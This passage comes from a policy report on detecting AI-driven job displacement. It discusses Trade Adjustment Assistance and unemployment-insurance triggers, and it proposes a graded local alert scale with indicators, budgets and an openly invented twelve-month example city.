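The framework recommends watching pay, labor force participation and underemployment as well. It also calls for a small government unit to track AI's effects and flag early signals for action. The unit would need its own thresholds, because unemployment would probably still be near normal when the unit's signals were most useful.

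### Trade Adjustment Assistance and proof of cause

None of the triggers described so far depends on why people lost their jobs. Wyden's bill also includes Transition Wages, which would support people displaced by AI while they retrain. Blake reports that they could receive up to 26 additional weeks of support, and cites a Roll Call account of income support lasting up to two years. AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* proposes a separate insurance scheme. Administrators of programmes like these have to determine which job losses were caused by AI.

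The United States has decades of experience with a similar question through Trade Adjustment Assistance, which Congress created in 1962 to help people who lost their jobs because of foreign competition. A group of workers, their union, their employer or a state official had to file a petition. The Labor Department then investigated whether imports or moving work abroad had contributed importantly to the layoffs. Approved workers could get training and more than two years of income support, including their ordinary unemployment benefits.

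The law gave investigators 40 days to decide, but they often took much longer when petitions surged. Many workers never applied or did not qualify. The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found that, where competition from China was strongest, disability payments rose more than thirty times as much as payments from Trade Adjustment Assistance, the programme designed for these workers.

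Estimates differ on how much the programme helped participants. In a 2012 evaluation for the Labor Department, the research firm Mathematica found that participants still earned less than similar workers four years later, partly because they had spent so long in training. The economist Benjamin Hyman later estimated the programme's effect by using the fact that some investigators approved more petitions than others. Workers approved because they had a lenient investigator earned about $50,000 more over ten years, although the yearly gain had faded by the end. Hyman's result is more convincing because chance largely determined which investigator a group got, whereas the participants in Mathematica's study chose to enter the programme and may have had worse prospects from the start.

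The programme also offered wage insurance to older workers. Anthropic cites US evidence that this insurance raised employment and paid for itself by reducing spending on unemployment benefits and increasing tax revenue, but notes less encouraging results from Canada and Germany.

In July 2022, the Labor Department had to stop approving new groups of workers because Congress had not renewed the programme. People who lost their jobs to imports after that could still claim ordinary unemployment benefits, but not this extra help.

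An AI version would probably be harder to run. For layoffs blamed on imports, investigators could check trade statistics and ask a factory's customers whether they had switched to foreign suppliers. No similar records show that software has taken over a job, and no employer in New York has admitted it on a layoff notice. A programme that relied on such admissions might help almost nobody, but opening it to workers from any firm that uses AI would soon extend it to most layoffs.

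### Does good insurance make AI warnings unnecessary?

The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* argues against special programmes because nobody knows which workers AI will affect most. It says the government should instead repair unemployment insurance and let it help whoever loses a job. The article cites AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's suggestion a decade ago that people stop training as radiologists. If Congress had responded with subsidies for radiologists, it would have helped people who turned out to be in high demand. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* also calls for a stronger safety net for people who lose their jobs "for any reason". The National Employment Law Project's *AI Is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't* adds that policymakers can act without knowing the scale or pace of displacement.

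For basic income support, it seems right to ignore why a job was lost. A family has to pay its rent whether it lost a job to software, a foreign supplier or a recession. Ignoring the cause also avoids petitions, investigations and arguments over who deserves help.

A common objection is that longer benefits discourage people from looking for work. Anthropic cites research from the 2007–09 recession and the pandemic that found little such effect, and Equitable Growth cites similar evidence from California. If AI left fewer jobs to find, it should matter even less if some people searched less.

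A better objection is that the national unemployment rate can rise little even when one occupation loses many jobs. If all of the roughly 2.6 million customer service representatives in the United States lost their jobs and none found another, national unemployment would rise from 4.0% to about 5.5%, just enough to meet the 5.5% trigger in the 2025 bill. If a fifth of them lost their jobs and none found another, the rate would rise by 0.3 points, too little to meet even the half-point test. State triggers help when the losses are concentrated in one place, but not when they are spread thinly across the country.

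The displaced representatives would still get ordinary benefits, and with unemployment at 4.3%, other employers would be hiring. But people with similar skills would be competing for the same jobs, so many might need longer to find work. A trigger could extend their benefits regardless of why they lost their jobs. For example, a state could add weeks for anyone whose occupation had twice its normal number of claims for three months. That would be easier to administer than requiring proof of AI displacement, although it would cause false alarms in small occupations.

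A more serious objection to relying on insurance alone is that some kinds of help need advance notice. Benefits can start quickly because the payment system already exists, even if it is old and slow, but training takes longer. If a college needs nine months to set up a course and students need twelve to complete it, the college has to start 21 months before employers need the graduates. Once unemployment has risen by half a percentage point, it is too late to prepare training for that wave of layoffs.

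The right help also depends on why the job was lost. An accountant laid off in a recession may do best to wait for firms to start hiring again. But if AI now does the work, waiting could use up months of benefits and savings, and retraining early would be better. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* argues that AI's uneven effects call for targeted policies that can adapt. Still, the radiologists' case is a good reason to begin with modest commitments, such as planning a course, and to spend more only as losses appear.

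Equitable Growth supports reforming unemployment insurance but says the program was never designed to handle a lasting change in the kinds of work people do. A good insurance system therefore reduces the harm from a missed warning, but warnings that show which occupations are in trouble are still useful.

### Money that does not wait for a trigger

Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat from Arizona, introduced a bill in September 2026 that would raise money before large-scale job losses appear. It would create a federal trust fund for workers, jobseekers and communities, paid for by the companies that benefit most from AI, according to his office's *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026). Supporters quoted in his office's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) say the bill would fund job training, paid work that leads to a credential, and a stronger safety net. They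 include Erika McEntarfer, the BLS commissioner whom President Trump dismissed.

Wyden has proposed a tax on data center operators for a similar purpose. Payroll taxes fund most unemployment insurance, so if AI replaces workers, revenue will shrink just as more people claim benefits. After the 2007–09 recession, many states cut benefit levels because their funds had run low. Revenue from taxes on AI companies or data centers should instead grow as businesses use more AI, although it could fall sharply if an investment boom ended.

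A trust fund would also suit training, which has to begin before unemployment rises. But its managers would still have to decide which occupations to help and when to increase spending. CERF's money for Cuba moved quickly because agencies had already agreed on the trigger and the plan as well as the budget.

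## A graded alert for AI displacement, worked through

An alert for AI displacement would need a trigger, a plan and a budget that officials had agreed on in advance. No country has such an alert. The design here is an illustration that borrows from the famine and labor cases. Its thresholds, budgets and twelve-month example are invented.

### Published proposals

Regulators have rarely said how much job loss would be too much. *The Human Utility Factor* (2026) covers 32 frameworks for governing AI and finds that none sets a numerical limit on total displacement. A company can obey every requirement of the EU's AI Act while cutting thousands of jobs.

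Anthropic's three tiers are the closest thing to a graded scale, but they depend on national unemployment, which would barely change if one occupation collapsed in one city.

*The Global South AI Labor Index* proposes a more detailed method for developing countries, where unemployment figures would miss much of the harm. The index has six parts: informal work, earnings, young people's routes into jobs, exposure to AI, underemployment, and digital readiness. Analysts would score each indicator from 0 to 100 against a baseline, such as the three years before generative AI spread. They would also rate their confidence in the data behind each part as high, medium or low. After the index had run for a year, they could revise its weights by back-testing.

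The index then averages the six parts, which can hide a serious problem. If one part scores 90 and the other five score 30, the average is only 40. The design here therefore keeps the index's early baseline and confidence labels but drops the average.

Goodger and Wierzbicka (2026) report in *The EU Needs Dedicated Capacity to Track AI’s Impact on Jobs* that the European Commission has promised an expert group to look for early warning tools. They also describe a workshop in Brussels where participants ranked possible indicators. The top four were vacancies for junior staff, AI exposure and adoption by occupation, changes in firm structure caused by AI, and labor's share of national income. Junior vacancies are well suited to grading one occupation in one city, but labor's share of income is too slow and too broad for that.

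### One occupation in one place

The alert would grade one group of occupations in one local area, such as customer service workers in a metropolitan area, because statewide totals may not show a local rise in job losses. *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) found no statewide rise through May 2026 in claims from occupations highly exposed to AI. In the San Francisco Bay Area, however, these claims rose by more than 50% after ChatGPT's release and stayed above the level in the rest of the state.

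Claims from exposed workers with a bachelor's degree also rose, from about 13,000 a month in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023. They were still about 16,000 in May 2026. The end of the pandemic technology boom probably explains much of the early rise, and the Bay Area's claims had begun shifting towards exposed occupations before ChatGPT came out. Anyone who looked only at the statewide total would have missed the rise, whatever its cause.

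The household survey (CPS) is too small to be useful at this scale. It reaches about 900 customer service representatives a month nationwide, so an area with 20,000 of the country's 2.6 million would have about seven in the sample. Claims records work better. If the area normally has 120 claims a month from these workers, chance would typically move a three-month total by about 5%. In a group a tenth of that size, chance would raise the total by 20% or more about one time in ten. Analysts should therefore merge small groups with similar ones until they normally have at least 100 claims a month.

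*The Iceberg Index* (Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) maps the skills that AI could perform across 923 occupations and about 3,000 counties. Treating each occupation in each county as a unit would create almost 2.8 million units with an average of 55 workers each, far too few to grade. The map could still help officials decide which larger groups to watch. The paper compares it to a map of earthquake zones, which identifies places at risk but does not predict when an earthquake will happen.

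### Seven indicators, from earliest to latest

| Indicator | Possible source | Delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI capability | Tests of new models on the occupation's tasks | Weeks after a model's release | Employers may not use what AI can do |
| Use of AI at work | AI companies' usage records | About a month, if the law required reports | Companies control the data |
| Vacancies and hiring | Online job postings and payroll records | About a week for postings, six weeks for payrolls | Some advertised jobs do not exist |
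| Separations | Layoff notices and unemployment claims | Notices come two months ahead, claims figures two to three weeks after the month ends | Many people never claim |
| Time out of work | Share of claimants still claiming after 15 weeks | About four months after a layoff | Some people give up and stop claiming |
| Lost income | State wage records | Four to nine months | The self-employed are missing |
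| Hardship | Missed rent, requests for food aid, people using up their benefits | Often six months or more after a layoff | It has many causes |

Measures of AI capability and use would inform the outlook for the coming months but not determine the current phase, because AI may be able to do a job long before employers let it. Goodger and Wierzbicka point out that most evidence on adoption is self-reported by people and businesses. AI companies have better records, but they benefit if everyone assumes that AI at work is inevitable. Goodger and Wierzbicka therefore want researchers to have a legal right to the data.

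Ajimoti, Tomaz and colleagues have tried linking such records to jobs. They combined one week of Claude conversations with Brazil's monthly records of jobs gained and lost in each occupation, and found no evidence of displacement. But one of their two models fitted poorly for the occupations in which people handed most work over to Claude, the ones that mattered most. Unlike official US data from employers, Brazil's records are both monthly and detailed, which would make them valuable for an alert.

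*How AI Forecasts AI Jobs* (Osborn, Valecha and colleagues, 2025) describes an index of job vacancies from the job site Indeed. It counts postings daily in 55 sectors, with national and regional figures, and comes out weekly.

Hyman and colleagues tested whether unemployment claims rise after layoffs that employers blame on AI. They chose six large employers that had announced such layoffs and compared the dates on their layoff notices with claims from their staff. Claims had been about 100 a week and jumped in the week of the layoffs. Roughly 58% of the people affected filed within ten weeks. Claims can therefore reveal a mass layoff almost immediately, but the test does not show whether they would also reveal gradual cuts, which *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) considers more typical of AI agents.

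Employers may also cut hiring without laying anyone off. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) simulates a labor market with 300 people and 25 firms in which AI systems compete for jobs. When AI cost 70% of a human wage, about 12 fewer people had jobs, 7 because of layoffs and 5 because of reduced hiring. When AI cost as much as a human worker, firms laid off nobody, but about 28 fewer people had jobs because AI won the openings by applying for more of them. The model assumes fixed wages and is not meant to predict real numbers, but it gives a good reason to track hiring as well as layoffs.

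### Five phases of severity

Analysts would determine the phase from hiring, new unemployment claims, and the share of claimants still claiming after 15 weeks. They would compare three-month averages with the seasonal norm for 2017–19, adjusted for the size of the group. Where records do not go back that far, analysts would need a later baseline.

| Phase | What people in the group face | Hiring below normal | New claims above normal | Share still claiming after 15 weeks |
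|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Normal | Jobs are about as easy to find and keep as usual | Under 15% | Under 20% | Less than 5 points above normal |
| 2 Strained | Beginners and job-seekers wait longer, but most workers keep their jobs | 15–29% | 20–49% | 5–9 points |
| 3 Serious | Many people who lose a job cannot find a similar one for months | 30–49% | 50–99% | 10–19 points |
| 4 Severe | Many households run down their savings or use up their benefits | 50–69% | 100–199% | 20–29 points |
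| 5 Collapse | The occupation can no longer support a large part of its local workforce | 70% or more | 200% or more | 30 points or more |

The group's phase is the median of its phases for hiring, claims and time out of work. If hiring is at Phase 3, claims at Phase 1 and time out of work at Phase 2, the group is in Phase 2. Using the median prevents one erratic number from setting off an alarm by itself. A hiring freeze without layoffs would still raise the group's phase eventually, because people who lose their jobs for other reasons would take longer to find new ones. The phase could take four months or more to rise, so the alert should also show the phase for each measure.

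The alert phase would rise as soon as the data supported a higher one, but fall only after the data had supported a lower one for three months in a row. This delay should avoid the problem with some benefit triggers, which can switch off while people are still out of work.

In a group of 20,000 with 120 claims in a normal month, doubling the number of claims would add 1,440 a year. If 58% of people who lost their jobs filed, as in the six California layoffs, that would mean about 2,500 extra job losses, or 12% of the group.

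### Grading the evidence for AI separately

A second grade would describe how strong the evidence is that AI is the cause.

| Grade | Evidence |
|---|---|
| No sign | Less exposed occupations in the same area are doing about as badly |
| Possible | The group is doing clearly worse than those occupations, and AI can do many of its tasks |
| Probable | Employers that adopted AI have also made deeper cuts than similar employers that did not |
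| Strong | Wage records confirm this, and reviewers have ruled out other likely causes, such as moving work abroad |

A gap between workers more and less exposed to AI would count only as "possible", because Meng and Chen found similar gaps after the 2001 and 2008–09 recessions. The two highest grades need evidence about individual employers. Hyman and colleagues say they cannot definitively attribute California's higher claims to AI without knowing which firms adopted it.

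Keeping the grades separate matters most in a recession. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* cites research suggesting that up to 90% of job losses from automation happen in the first year of recessions. If AI follows that pattern, displacement and ordinary layoffs will often happen at the same time. A committee that had to separate them before raising an alarm might not raise it before people's benefits ran out.

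The phase would determine how much help people get, and the evidence on AI would influence what kind of help they get. Anthropic warns that some measures suited to a temporary shock could make a permanent change worse. For example, paying companies to keep staff can help workers through a recession but may only postpone the loss of jobs that AI has taken over.

### Who issues the alert and who acts on it

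The Foundation for American Innovation's *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts* proposes that a small group of independent experts analyze linked data on AI and jobs and report regularly to the Labor Department, Congress and the public. A similar panel could decide the grade for AI as the cause and review any group that reached Phase 4 or 5. It would have ten days for each review, which would not delay the scheduled release of the calculated phase. If the panel moved a group up or down a phase, it would have to publish its reasons next to the original result.

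California already announces its tracker's release dates months ahead. According to California EDD's *AI and the Labor Market*, they fall 12 to 23 days after the end of each month. The September 2026 update shows why the alert should use averages. California Policy Lab reported that claims from highly exposed occupations had risen since August, but that the three-month average had fallen by 4.4% on one exposure measure and 9.1% on the other.

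The state hides very small counts to protect privacy and revises earlier months as late claims arrive. The alert would use the first published figures, and a later revision would not cancel help that had already started. If one of the three measures were missing, the true phase would lie between the phases of the other two. With hiring at Phase 2 and claims at Phase 4, the alert would read "at least Phase 2, possibly as high as 4" and carry a low-confidence label.

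Each phase would also need an action, a budget and somebody responsible. The figures below are for a group of 20,000 workers.

| Phase | Action | Budget | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep contact lists, training plans and payment systems up to date | $50,000 a year | State employment department |
| 2 | Phone new claimants, offer job-search help, ask large employers about their plans and draft a retraining course | $400,000 | Local workforce board |
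| 3 | Open 200 training places at $6,000 each | $1.2 million | Community college |
| 4 | Pay 1,500 people 13 extra weeks of benefits at $400 a week | $7.8 million | State employment department |
| 5 | Pay 4,000 people 26 extra weeks at the same rate | $41.6 million | State employment department, with federal money |

The actions become more expensive at higher phases, in keeping with the cost-loss rule. The legislature would put the money in a reserve beforehand so that it didn't have to vote again during a crisis. Grattan Institute's *AI is coming. Prepare for the worst* argues that Australia should likewise have policy options ready for mass displacement, although it thinks AI is more likely to help workers than replace them at scale in the near term.

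### Twelve months in an invented city

Port Ellis is an invented metropolitan area with 20,000 customer service workers. The table compares three-month averages with normal levels. Officials publish each month's figures in the middle of the next month.

| Month | Hiring | New claims | Share still claiming after 15 weeks | Claims in less exposed occupations | Phase | AI as the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
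| January | −3% | +2% | 0 points | +1% | 1 | No sign |
| February | −10% | +13% | +1 | +4% | 1 | No sign |
| March | −19% | +29% | +2 | +8% | 2 | Possible |
| April | −26% | +41% | +4 | +18% | 2 | Possible |
| May | −27% | +38% | +6 | +30% | 2 | No sign |
| June | −22% | +24% | +6 | +34% | 2 | No sign |
| July | −19% | +12% | +4 | +26% | 2 | No sign |
| August | −23% | +8% | +3 | +12% | 2 | No sign |
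| September | −34% | +11% | +6 | +4% | 2 | Possible |
| October | −43% | +26% | +9 | +2% | 2 | Possible |
| November | −49% | +58% | +12 | +2% | 3 | Probable |
| December | −54% | +104% | +17 | +2% | 4 | Probable |

An ordinary downturn causes the job losses in spring. Banks and retailers cut call centre staff before other employers start laying people off, so in March customer service looks much worse than other work. Two local employers have just bought AI phone agents, and the panel grades AI as a "possible" cause. The workforce board starts phoning claimants and pays a college $60,000 to draft a course to retrain customer service workers for jobs in medical offices.

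By May, other occupations are doing almost as badly, so the panel withdraws its AI grade. The warning about AI was a false alarm, but the phase was correct, and the job-search help went to people who needed it. The main waste is the $60,000 course, which the college puts aside.

The downturn fades over the summer. The July and August figures would put the group back in Phase 1, but two months of better figures are not enough to lower the phase. In September, hiring is 34% below normal, even though claims are almost back to their usual level and other occupations have recovered. A tracker based only on claims would show little sign of a problem. The panel again grades AI as a possible cause, and the college goes back to its draft course.

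Layoffs follow in November. Employers say in their notices that software will answer the calls, and those that use AI phone agents have cut hiring about twice as much as those that do not. The Phase 3 alert comes out in mid-December, and training can begin in January because the course already exists. The December figures, published in mid-January, trigger the extra benefits. Someone laid off in October would use up 26 weeks of ordinary benefits in April, so the extension arrives in time.

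From October to December, the area has about 370 more claims than normal, which suggests roughly 650 extra job losses. If employers normally hire 600 customer service workers a month, they also make about 970 fewer hires over the same period. Some of that drop in hiring reflects people staying in their jobs longer, so the extra job losses and the missing hires cannot simply be added.

The alert is still slower than it could be. Hiring reaches the Phase 3 level in September, two months before the group as a whole does. Officials could take cheap steps, such as finding teachers for the course, based on hiring alone, and wait for a second measure before taking expensive ones.

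### Testing the scale on past job losses

Before using the scale, analysts should test it on past crises. They would need to set the rules first and then use only the figures officials had at the time, with the original delays and errors. To measure the actual harm, they could use wage records to count how many people in each group were earning at least 20% less two years later. Holzer (2024), in *Job Loss, Displacement and AI*, reports that losses of 20–30% are not uncommon among displaced workers who find new jobs.

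Quiet periods would inflate the score, as they do for FEWS NET's forecasts, so the score should cover only groups whose phase changed or should have changed. Analysts would count misses, false alarms and months of lead time.

Each episode would test something different:

- **The 2001 and 2008–09 recessions.** The phases should rise, but the AI grade should never get past "possible".
- **The 2020 pandemic.** Almost every group would reach a high phase at once, so this would mainly test how quickly officials could publish the alert and pay people. In-person jobs suffered most, so the AI grade should stay at "no sign".
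- **Chinese imports.** Analysts would replace exposure to AI with exposure to imports, then see whether the scale identified the right places and the right cause while the losses were happening.

US manufacturing lost 5 million jobs between 2000 and 2010. Holzer blames both robots and trade with China, and says that the analysis came only after the damage was done. A slow decline like this is hard to detect with any system that looks for sudden changes. If employment in a group falls 5% a year, a comparison with the previous year never shows a loss of more than 5%, but after five years the group has lost 23% of its jobs. Layoffs might stay near normal throughout if employers did not replace people who left. The backtest might therefore show that the scale needs a fourth measure, the group's total employment compared with its level in a fixed year.

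Short data series would limit these tests. California's claims by occupation begin in 2017, and Indeed's index compares postings with their level in February 2020. For earlier episodes, analysts would have to use industries instead of occupations and hiring records instead of online postings. They could test the full scale only on 2020, the least typical of the four episodes. The episodes also overlap, because manufacturing's worst decade included both recessions. Even with results for hundreds of cities, analysts would have only a few independent crises, so they should use some crises to set the thresholds and the others to test the scale.

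### Where job loss differs from hunger

Malnutrition and death rates give the most severe IPC phases a physical basis, but job loss has no equivalent. A person with savings and a working partner may manage for a year, while someone else loses their home after two months. It is best to base the thresholds on the consequences of job loss. If past data showed that missed rent rose steeply once claims had doubled, a doubling of claims would be a good threshold for Phase 4. If hardship rose with no obvious turning point, the threshold would be a value judgement, and the legislature should make it openly. The IPC's rule that 20% of people must be in a phase is also partly a convention.

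*Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* suggests that employers voluntarily disclose their plans to use AI agents and give affected workers advance notice. This could give earlier warning where employers cooperate, but the alert cannot depend on it because employers can choose what to say about AI. The phases therefore rely on data on claims, job postings and payrolls, which are already collected for other purposes. Countries outside the United States would have to work this way anyway, since *GAGI* (2026) found that no other G7 country publishes a count of job losses that employers attribute to AI. The cause grade depends more on what employers disclose, and without legal access to information about which firms use AI, it might rarely rise above "possible".

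An alert about job losses could itself affect hiring and what people study, whereas a drought forecast does not affect the rain. Students might abandon a course that would have led to work, and employers might decide that their competitors had already automated. Some of this would be useful, since fewer people should train for a shrinking occupation. To limit the harm, the alert should report current conditions in every occupation and show where related jobs are growing. To measure the effect, officials could spend the first year giving the grades to agencies everywhere but publishing them in only half of the areas, chosen at random, and then compare college applications and job postings between the two halves.

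AI may also spread too fast for monthly figures to show it in time. Suppose the largest call centre in Port Ellis replaces 2,000 people in the first week of March. If 58% of them file within ten weeks, that adds 1,160 claims to the usual 280 or so, but the March figures do not come out until mid-April. A weekly rule would let officials issue an emergency alert in the third week if claims tripled for two weeks in a row, without waiting for the averages. Officials should also have learned of the layoffs in January from the 60-day notice.

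*The Human Utility Factor* argues that economic indicators can stay stable as automation grows and then shift abruptly. In that case, even weekly data might give little warning, and the outlook based on AI's capabilities and use would matter more than the current phase. The outlook would probably be wrong often, so officials should use it only for steps that are cheap or would be useful even if the forecast is wrong, such as repairing old benefit payment systems.
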